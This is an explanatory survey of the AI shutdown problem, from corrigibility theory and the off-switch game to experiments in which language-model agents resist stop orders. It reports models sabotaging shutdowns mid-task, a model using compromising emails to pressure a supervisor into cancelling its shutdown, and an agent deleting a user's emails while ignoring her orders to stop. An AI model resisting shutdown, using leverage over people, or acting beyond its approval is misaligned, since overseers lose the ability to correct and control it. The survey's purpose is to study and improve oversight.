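- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself, and builds other agents only if they are corrigible too.

Corrigibility therefore requires more than interruptibility. An agent that leaves a stop button broken fails the third condition, even though it has not worked against its operator.

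Soares and colleagues then study a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility for the task while the button stays unpressed, and a fixed reward for shutting down once somebody presses it. The difficulty is choosing the size of the reward. Suppose the task is worth 10, the programmers will press the button with a probability of one half, and the agent can block the button or press it itself, losing 1 either way. If the reward is 2, leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average and blocking it is worth 9. If the reward is 20, leaving it alone is worth 15 on average and pressing it is worth 19. Only a reward fairly close to 10 gives the agent no reason to interfere. A reward that is too high may be more dangerous than one that is too low, because an agent that cannot reach the button might do harm to make its programmers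 press it.

A fixed reward for shutting down soon becomes too high or too low, because the agent's prospects change as it works. Soares and colleagues examine Armstrong's technique of utility indifference, which adjusts the reward after each action so that the agent always expects the same utility from shutting down as it would if nobody pressed the button. The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, but will not spend any resources to influence whether that happens. It behaves as if no one will ever press the button, like the learners in Orseau and Armstrong's later scheme for safe interruptibility.

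The adjustment causes trouble when an agent has to write the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when somebody presses the shutdown button takes extra work. The agent will not do even a little of it, because the adjustment compensates it in full for whatever goes wrong in a shutdown, including a crane that keeps moving.

Such an agent also has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after any bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads. Because the agent values every plan by what happens if the button stays unpressed, it values this one at 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical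 cases might fix this, but they see the building-site problem as harder because it comes from the compensation itself.

They also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. The agent would still gain from any form of manipulation that the penalty does not cover, so it would search for one. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element next to the heating coil. In 2015 they concluded that nobody had solved even this small problem.

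### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and it moves first. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

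Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible, and switching off is worth 0. If the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U is not negative, then waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative. It is worth strictly more if the robot considers both positive and negative values of U possible.

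Suppose a purchasing agent can place an order that its operator will either welcome (a value of +10) or regret (−20). The agent puts the probability that she will welcome it at 0.8.

- Ordering without asking: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switching itself off: 0
- Asking first: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The operator's veto is worth 4 to the agent, because it removes a one in five chance of losing 20. The veto has this value only if her decision depends on the quality of the order. If she let 80% of orders through at random, asking would be worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the agent would do better to go ahead, which is worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken a random switch-off to a lightning strike, which a robot has every reason to guard against. They say their robot, unlike an indifferent one, has a positive reason to keep its off switch, because it treats the switch as a source of information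 about its goal.

People make mistakes, though. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the order is good or bad, asking is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

Ordering without asking is still worth 4, so the agent stops deferring once e exceeds one third. A more confident agent stops deferring at a lower error rate. If it is 99% sure that she will welcome the order, ordering alone is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it goes ahead without asking at an error rate of just 2%. People would sometimes want this behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

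"The Off-Switch Game" assumes that human mistakes become rarer as more depends on the decision, which is a milder assumption than a constant error rate e. The probability that the operator allows an action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable operator. With β at 10, the operator blocks 27% of the good orders and allows 12% of the bad ones. Asking is then worth about 5.4, and the agent still defers. With β at 20, asking is worth about 3.9, and the agent stops asking.

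They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action when it becomes slightly better for her, and a correction is any decision she makes that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain and the human is more responsive, and less willing when its opinion is stronger and she overrides it more often.

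Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making an agent very unsure, so that it will accept a stop, reduces its performance. The system creates the most value when the agent's uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces that value more steeply as the number of possible actions grows. An agent that is too unsure can't pick a sensible action to propose.

### Where the incentive to defer runs out

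In the game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise as an important limitation. Suppose the purchasing agent could find out what the operator wants by reading her old emails. It would then get the full 8 without asking, while asking would still be worth 8 − 12e. If there is any chance of human error, the agent does better to disable the switch, read the emails and decide alone.

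Soares and colleagues raised a related objection before the off-switch game existed. They imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it never doubts the instruction to maximise satisfaction, which is where the mistake lies, so it still resists anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people. A robot in the off-switch game has the same weakness if its designers gave it the wrong account of how human behaviour reveals human wishes.

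In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth argues that an agent's uncertainty about what the human wants is not enough to guarantee that it will accept a stop in the off-switch game. The agent must also value what it would learn from the human's answer, and that answer must reflect what she actually wants.

The original game also assumes that the human knows exactly what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each side know things that the other does not, and an agent may then bypass even a perfectly rational human. For example, suppose half of the orders come with a refund and a small credit, so that an unwanted order brings +1 instead of −20. Only the agent has read this clause. If the operator does not want the goods, she refuses every such order, because as far as she knows, an unwanted order is worth −9.5 on average. For an order with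 the clause, asking is worth 8 and going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, so the agent serves her best by not asking. The agent could mention the clause if it had the chance, but sharing information does not reliably make an agent defer more. In this version of the game, giving either side more information can make the agent defer more or less.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, makes the off-switch model more rigorous by treating the human's rationality and the robot's uncertainty as matters of chance. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that its irrational human minimises her own utility, which real people don't do. In their version, the robot learns from the choices of a human who is rational only within her cognitive limits.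 They prove that the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty. Standard neural networks do not meet this condition because they output only a single best estimate of her wishes.

Benavoli and colleagues point to another problem in language models' training data. Annotators have to pick one of two answers even if they find them impossible to compare, so the same annotator may choose differently on different days. A system that learns from these choices will underestimate how rational the annotator is, and in the off-switch game a system defers less to a human it considers less rational. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting annotators say that they cannot choose.

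### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks what agents would do under assumptions much weaker than expected utility maximization. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement matters because a useless agent is easy to make safe, but developers might then build a useful agent that is not safe.

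In his basic setting the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the probability of a shutdown. His first theorem covers any agent that satisfies six conditions:

- *Option Set Independence.* Whether it prefers one prospect to another does not depend on what else is available.
- *Backward Induction.* It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting its next choice and using the prediction to judge its present options.
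- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* Other things equal, it does not matter to the agent whether it has tried to tamper with the button.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* Moving probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- *Transitivity.* If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
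- *Better Chances.* It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a smaller one.

Thornley proves that a goal-directed agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown. Only an agent with no preference between the two can be relied on to leave the button alone.

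His second theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom lack such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and each run is either short or long and yields 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. Suppose it also satisfies Completeness, which means that for any two prospects it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. If it ranks a short run with 3 facts equal to a long run with 2, it must rank a short run with 4 facts above that long run and a short run with 2 facts below it. Each long run can therefore equal at most one short run, so the agent can rank at most 6 of the 36 short-long pairs as equal. In each of the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a preference and therefore a reason to influence the button.

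Tampering usually takes time or computing power, and Thornley's third theorem shows how much a patient agent may be willing to sacrifice for it. A useful fact-finder should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If it is also indifferent between a run that ends after today and a run that includes an idle tomorrow, it will prefer a run with no facts today and 101 tomorrow to a run with 50 facts today followed by a shutdown. It will therefore give up all 50 of today's facts to stay on. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button. Designers could make it less patient, but an agent that looks only one step ahead would be nearly useless.

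Thornley uses the theorems to guide his search for a solution, since a safe agent has to violate at least one of their conditions. The natural candidate is training agents to dislike tampering. He doubts that this can be more than part of the solution, because developers can punish only the kinds of tampering they think of. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid only that, and later build a decoy button or mislead the person who would press the real one. The aversion might also be too weak to prevent tampering when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

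### Agents that do not compare short runs with long ones

Thornley later dropped Completeness, the condition that rules out preferential gaps. A person has a preferential gap between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea if she prefers neither, and still prefers neither when the seaside hotel adds free breakfast. If she had ranked the two holidays exactly equal, the breakfast would have made her prefer the sea. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) applies this idea to the length of an agent's run. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finder therefore prefers 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long, but has no preference between a short run and a long one in any of the 36 possible pairs.

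Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce agents like this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes their experiments on small grids, where an agent collects coins and can step on a button that makes the run last longer. Cullen and colleagues used a reward called DReST to train the agents to choose at random among the available run lengths, then scored them on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the sum of −p · log₂ p over the possible lengths, where p is the probability that the agent's run has that length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half of the time and about 0.47 if it picks one of them 90% of the time. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

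A perfectly neutral agent on such a grid still prolongs its run half the time. The training removes the systematic tendency towards longer runs, the source of the resistance in Thornley's theorems, but it doesn't teach the agent to obey anyone. Obedience would have to come from how the agent responds to an actual order.

### Whether obedience should come first

Researchers also disagree about what a solution would be. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a shutdown problem as a chain of causes. The system's first decision can influence the human's instruction. The system then decides whether to obey, which affects whether it actually shuts down, and the shutdown affects the human's utility. The definition separates obeying from shutting down and counts the system as off only if its subagents are off too. The paper considers the problem solved if the human's expected utility is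 not negative, so an agent could ignore a mistaken order and still count as a success.

Benavoli and colleagues want a stop order to bind regardless of how good the agent thinks its reasons are. They begin with a utility that adds a value for the task to a value for being on or off. An agent with this utility has the same preference between on and off whatever its operator has told it, so it runs into the difficulty that Thornley proved. The value of being off must instead depend on the order, so that off is better than on if the operator said "stop" and worse if she didn't.

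Even then, no finite penalty for disobeying is safe. If the penalty for evading a stop order is 1,000 points, an agent that expects 1,001 points from finishing its task will evade the order. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give up the Archimedean property, which rules out any value that is infinitely larger than another. Their agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. They argue that an agent with this ranking can be both useful and possible to shut down. They also suggest the same structure could put a developer's standing instructions above a user's requests.

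They concede that such a preference is hard to learn from data about human choices. A strict ranking may also produce odd behaviour when the agent is unsure whether it would succeed in obeying. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because it might use large amounts of resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. If obedience always outranks the task, no amount of resources is too much to use on another check. As of October 2026, Perez judges that engineers have made real progress on resistance to shutdown but have not found a robust solution.

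### From resisting shutdown to causing a catastrophe

People who warn that AI could destroy humanity are often told that somebody would just turn it off, and they cite the shutdown problem in response. Thorstad argues that for this response to work, they need to show that it is hard to build a competent agent that will stop in the specific case where its actions would lead to such a catastrophe. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this.

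Instrumental convergence shows that staying on helps with a wide range of goals, each considered on its own. But an agent may have many goals, and some, such as respecting what people want, can give it reason not to stay on. Even an agent that avoids shutdown during an ordinary task might not do so when continuing would be catastrophic, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals it might have. To conclude that it would still avoid shutdown, one has to assume that it places no value on human welfare or that its other goals outweigh human welfare. Thorstad accepts that such assumptions could be true but wants them stated and defended. He finds the experiments on language models too limited to support them.

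Thorstad's objection to Thornley's first theorem starts with his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to leaving it, but once asked, he prefers dropping it. Thornley's agent compares being on with being off before anyone has made a request. In Thorstad's enriched version of the setting, a human can first ask the agent to shut down. First, the request is evidence that carrying on may be harmful. Suppose the purchasing agent had been 99% sure that its operator would welcome the order, and her request to stop lowers this to 50%. The order is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, so the agent does better to switch itself off. Second, the request becomes part of the history that the agent evaluates. An agent that gives weight to human wishes will not rank defying a request equal to honouring it, so it no longer satisfies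 Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

Thornley's paper already contains part of an answer. He argues that developers cannot tell whether an aversion to tampering is general or strong enough. Thorstad responds that this matters only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to desist. He argues that an agent may sometimes fail to do what people want and still be very far from having that disposition.

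The enriched setting begins with the human's request, so it leaves out an agent that foresees the request and acts earlier, for example by hiding the work that would prompt it. An agent that regards her judgement as useful evidence has no reason to hide anything, but one that does not will not be persuaded by her request either. Soares and colleagues had made the same point about an agent that knows what its programmers intended and continues to pursue something else. No theorem can settle the dispute, because it depends on whether training produces agents that give weight to human objections, and whether they still do so when there are strong reasons to carry on.

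Thorstad's disagreement with a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) depends on the same question. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed perfectly in training. Suppose one of these functions favours shutting down in a new situation. If we swap its reward for being off with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, the resulting function fits the training just as well and favours staying on, at least if the agent gives enough weight to the future. If there are many such states, nearly all the candidate functions favour staying on. Thorstad disputes the assumption that these functions are equally likely. He argues that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, and he cites evidence that current models apply what they have learned to new cases in a similar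 way. He grants that they do so imperfectly, and that training might include too few stop requests.

Thorstad's last argument is about how much an agent loses by being neutral about the length of its run. If an agent on the coin grid can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, a perfectly neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary one takes the long run and collects 100. Both get full marks for Usefulness, because the measure compares an agent only with others whose runs are equally long. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by "useful". Thornley's second theorem suggests that some loss may be unavoidable, because an agent that satisfies Completeness and ranks 100 coins above one also has a reason to keep people away from the button. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents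 are to resist without the training, and on how much they lose on real work, where a longer run may add much less than it does in this example.

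## How language-model agents respond when told to stop

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language-model agents resist being stopped. The results depend heavily on how the model receives the order to stop and what else it has been asked to do.

A stop order typed to the model is added to the same text as the rest of its input, and the agent stops only if the model's next output contains no further requests to the harness. That text still includes the operator's earlier request to finish the task, so the model has to determine which instruction takes priority.

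The harness may hold back an order to stop until the current action has finished. In a long session, it may also condense the earlier conversation to save space and lose an instruction that limited what the agent could do. Or the model may accept the order but misunderstand what stopping involves, as happened in an experiment with a series of maths problems.

### A shutdown halfway through a task

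Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown that would have cut their task short. OpenAI's o3 did this often, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did it less. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tried to find out why in an experiment described in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025).

The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a command that delivers maths problems one at a time. The model had to keep calling it until it received the word "Done", and then submit its answers to all the problems. The third call returned a problem and a notice that the next call would shut the model down, which would prevent it from ever submitting its answers. The team counted an episode as compliant only if the model made that call in its very next step, so an episode in which it looked through some files first counted as a failure even if it then made the call.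 Palisade, by contrast, had counted only successful sabotage.

Gemini complied with the shutdown notice in 7% of 1,000 episodes when it had no advance warning, and in 84% when the team told it beforehand that it might receive one and must comply. Compliance rose to 100% when the team then told it that accepting the shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, and remained at 100% when the team added that the shutdown would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one.

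In a control condition, the team restored the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini again complied every time. The team also ran 500 episodes each with OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown under the clarified instructions, with or without the threat of replacement, and both complied fully in the control condition.

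The 7% is not a rate of obedience, because nobody in that condition had asked the model to accept a shutdown. The model had a task and learned that one more step would make the task impossible. Its other actions included trying to submit the answers early or save them, which a user might well have wanted. With the advance warning, some of the remaining failures involved tampering with the shutdown, but the team does not report how many.

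The rise from 84% to 100% also has two possible causes, because the clarified instructions both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep making calls. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes made no call because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown. The strict measure counted these episodes as failures, although an operator who orders an agent to stop would normally be satisfied if it did nothing.

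Even 1,000 successes out of 1,000 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. For the 500 episodes with each OpenAI model, the limit is about 0.6%. Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions would work generally, and thinks resistance could plausibly return in a modified environment or a larger sample.

### Ambiguity or instrumental reasoning

Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to ambiguous instructions. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning always referred to finishing the maths task or at least saving its progress. If the model valued its own survival, it should have shown this when threatened with being wiped and in the control condition, where it had nothing left to do, but it did not in either case. The team therefore sees a risk of accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to unintended harm,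 and finds no strong evidence that the model was pursuing its own agenda. The team does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, which this environment is too noisy to measure.

Palisade had also tried clarifying its instructions, but this did not eliminate the resistance to shutdown. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own environment and found it less effective than Google DeepMind's own wording. Both groups were trying to tell the model clearly that it should allow the shutdown, so an operator with less time to experiment could easily write the weaker version.

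A commenter on the Google DeepMind post suggested instead that the model recognises that staying on helps with its task, but gives this less weight than an explicit instruction to shut down. On this account, the reasoning behind instrumental convergence is still present when the model complies. The commenter expects such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Developers could forbid resistance to shutdown in the instructions and still miss other unwanted actions that would help with the task.

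One of the investigators replied that instrumental reasoning has a narrow form and a general form. In the narrow form, a model sees that a shutdown would keep it from finishing its current task, so it tries to avoid the shutdown. In the general form, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The investigator thought the narrow form, together with instruction-following, explained all the results. The commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that a model that reasons this way about one task needs only to notice that the same reasoning applies to many others.

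Both sides accept that the model connected the shutdown with failing at its task. The control condition cannot decide between them, because a model that stays on only to finish its task has no reason to do so once it has submitted the answers. They disagree about what would happen when no instruction covers the situation. If the problem is ambiguity, developers could solve most cases by training a general rule that a stop order outranks a task. If the problem is instrumental reasoning, that rule has to hold against whatever reasons a more capable model finds for continuing. Testing this would require giving models many kinds of task, and stop orders that don't say which takes priority.

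According to Thorstad, a wider study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that several leading models often resisted a shutdown that interrupted their task, and that clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance but did not remove it in every model.

### When the model may recognise a test

In some of the Google DeepMind episodes, Gemini reasoned that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge, which was to complete the maths task despite the notice. Such reasoning appeared in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without an advance warning and in 89% of those with one. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro itself classify the reasoning in these episodes, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

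The second percentage is higher, but it applies to far fewer episodes. The approximate numbers per 1,000 episodes follow from the reported percentages:

| Advance warning | Complied at once | Did not comply, reasoning mentioned a possible test | Did not comply, no such mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 310 | 620 |
| Told to comply with a shutdown | 840 | 140 | 20 |

The warning removed nearly all the non-compliance in episodes where the model's reasoning did not mention a test, and about half in episodes where it did. One explanation is that the model disobeyed a direct instruction mainly when it thought the instruction was part of a game. But the team does not report how often the model mentioned a possible test when it complied. If it did so just as often, the suspicion would not explain the failures. A model's written reasoning may also leave out things that affected what it did.

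A model that suspects a stop order is a safety test could just as well comply, because such tests usually measure compliance. Its score would then be too high, as with the policies Langlois and Everitt found that behaved well only where the supervisor checked.

If a model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test, the test cannot show how often the model would obey a stop order during ordinary work. More realistic tests reduce this problem, but the tester can never be sure that the model hasn't recognised the test. A test can still show that a model can understand and carry out a stop order, or that certain instructions can lead it to resist one.

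The same doubt applies to a result in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on how the company tested the model before release. According to Thorstad, testers gave Claude fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock. The emails also contained compromising information about the supervisor, which Claude used to pressure him to cancel the shutdown.

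Claude had received no order to stop. It read about the plan to shut it down and acted before the shutdown happened, so the result cannot be compared with Gemini's compliance rates. Thorstad concludes from it only that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations. This result and the Google DeepMind experiment date from the same year, and neither can show how models released since then would respond.

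### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw kept working through a real inbox while its user, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, ordered it to stop. OpenClaw is an open-source program that people can run on their own computers and direct through a chat app.

Yue described the incident in posts that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. She had asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshots show that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. Yue reported that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

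She said OpenClaw had lost her original instruction. The same procedure had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary so that the text fits within what the model can process at once. If the summary left out the condition that OpenClaw wait for her approval, the model would have continued with only the task of cleaning up the inbox.

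This explains why the deletions started, but not why her three orders failed to stop them. Those orders were new, so they cannot have been in the part of the conversation that OpenClaw had already condensed. PC Gamer (2026) reports a later reply to Yue on X, which said that sending only the word "stop" would have aborted the task, and that she could have repeated it if several tasks were waiting. Yue's messages all contained other words. She agreed with another user that she had made a rookie mistake.

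The program's code supports the explanation about the wording. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the older version recognized "/stop" and six single words, among them "stop", "abort" and "wait". When a message consisted only of one of these, the harness ended the run itself instead of leaving the decision to the model. Release notes published within days of the incident (OpenClaw, 2026) list additions such as "stop openclaw", "please stop", stop words in other languages and the exact phrase "do not do that". Two of Yue's three orders would therefore work in the newer version. The other, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the phrases in the notes.

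The harness still requires the whole message to match an accepted stop phrase. This prevents "stop the newsletters from coming" from ending a run, but a frightened user has to come up with one of those phrases. Anything else goes to the model as ordinary conversation. According to OpenClaw's later documentation, a message that arrives during a run joins that run if the run can accept messages, and otherwise waits until it ends. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* adds that a new message does not interrupt an action already under way.

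An agent can do a lot of damage in one action. In Yue's screenshots, the agent's commands include a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. If a single command contains such a loop, and messages are held until the command finishes, an order to stop will reach the model only after the emails are gone. The screenshots don't show whether Yue's orders were delayed in this way or reached the model and failed to change what it did.

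The size of the loss is uncertain too. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents, mentions hundreds of emails but labels this text as AI-generated. The title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* uses more cautious wording: the agent "reportedly tried" to delete them. PC Gamer's writer found it odd that Yue never sent "stop" on its own and raised the possibility that the story was not real.

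If her account is right, the requirement for approval existed only as a sentence in the conversation. A harness that blocked every deletion until she clicked to approve it would have kept doing so after the compaction, so she would not have needed to stop anything.

### How often people interrupt agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for such approval by default, but many users switch these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The share rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions.

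More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops. According to Anthropic, this is because beginners check each action beforehand and seldom need to step in, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, on which interruptions are more common at every experience level.

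This makes the stop mechanism more important for experienced users than for beginners. A user who has to approve every action can prevent one by withholding approval, but once approval is switched off, the user has to notice the problem and tell the agent to stop in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to do either. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and a user may stop watching during a turn that long.

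Most of the interruptions had practical reasons that had little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical information or correct something. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Users also stepped in because they had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). An agent that treated every interruption as an attempt to shut it down would misunderstand most of them, since many users want the work to continue in a different way.

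Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on difficult tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In a sample of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic sees this as a useful addition to human oversight, but says Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that has lost an instruction, as Yue believed hers had, may also fail to recognize that it should ask.

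Fewer interruptions do not necessarily mean weaker oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so people may have had less to correct. The study measures how often users interrupt, not how quickly the agent halts or how much it has done by then.

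Delay matters most when an action cannot be undone. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of its privacy rules, and it could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

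### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A user who spots a mistake may want to correct the model while it is reasoning, without making it start again. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle this on maths and programming problems. They let a model finish its reasoning on a problem, then cut that reasoning off at a chosen point between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted an interruption and let the model continue from there.

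One version of the test used a marker that closes the reasoning phase, so that the model had to answer at once. Accuracy was generally higher the later the marker was inserted. But after an early interruption on a hard problem, the models often went on reasoning inside the answer. This could make the answer ten times as long as usual, so the user still had to wait. In programming tasks, some of this reasoning appeared in the code comments.

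Wu and colleagues also asked models to hurry without forcing them to answer. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, two model families that anyone can download, usually shortened their work. But on hard problems they sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and answered wrongly, which lowered accuracy by up to 30%. A third model, Magistral, hardly changed its pace.

Corrections reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they came late in the reasoning. In one programming problem, a jury awards scores from 0 to some maximum, and the interruption changes the lowest score to 1. Models often went back to the original wording, questioned whether the correction was right and continued with the old range, even though they had standing instructions to expect updates from the user. GPT-OSS rarely questioned corrections. The smallest of three Qwen3 models handled corrections badly even on simple problems,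 while the two larger ones did much better.

These results measure whether a model can use an interruption, but not whether it would accept being stopped, because the models had no tools and nothing to gain by staying on. Most were also small compared with the leading commercial models, whose developers do not let outsiders insert text partway through a model's reasoning. Even so, an agent that misunderstands a correction can do as much damage as one that rejects it, particularly if the correction was meant to stop a payment or a deletion.

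Wu and colleagues partly fixed this by adding a short passage after each correction, written in the model's voice, saying it had checked that the update came from the user, although it had made no such check. This solved the problem on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on the harder maths and programming tasks. But anyone able to insert text at that point could add the same assurance to a false order, so a model that learns to rely on it may become easier to correct and also more vulnerable to prompt injection.

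## Stop mechanisms that work without the agent's cooperation

An operator can stop an agent without the model's cooperation because the model can only request actions, such as payments, and the harness has to carry them out. The harness is conventional software, so, as Perez points out, conventional measures halt it whatever the model writes. The operator can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection. These measures work even if the agent misunderstands, ignores or never receives an order to stop, but each halts only part of the system.

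Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The harness runs on a rented cloud server, the model runs on its developer's machines, and the agent logs in to the wholesaler's bank account with its own credentials. The agent starts paying every invoice twice. When somebody at the wholesaler notices, the agent has just sent the bank another payment instruction.

### Where a stop order can act

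The table adapts Perez's list of the sites at which somebody can halt a running agent.

| Where the stop acts | What halts | What may keep running | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Further requests, if the model complies | Actions already under way, and everything else if the model does not comply | Anyone who can write to the agent |
| Harness | The cycle of model calls and tool use | Jobs handed to other systems; a second copy of the harness | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
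| Credentials and permissions | New actions that need the withdrawn access | Work a service has already accepted; access through other credentials | The company using the agent, and the service that checks the credentials |
| Network | Traffic to the blocked destinations | Local work, and remote jobs already started | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
| Servers running the model | New output from the model | The harness, with requests it has already received | The model's provider |
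| Chips and their power supply | All computing on that hardware | Copies on other hardware; the effects of anything already sent | The data centre or utility; chip makers or regulators, under current proposals |

None of these stops can recall a payment instruction that the bank has already accepted. Ending the harness ends the process that sent the instruction, but the bank's computers will still carry it out. Gulf News describes a similar payment agent and notes that the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, had completed or could still be stopped. Perez includes sent messages, placed orders and altered records among the actions that a stop does not undo.

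An abrupt stop can also leave the wholesaler unsure whether a payment went through. If the harness records payments only after the bank confirms them, and someone kills it after it sends a payment but before the confirmation arrives, that payment will be missing from its records. After a restart, the agent will think the invoice is unpaid and pay it again.

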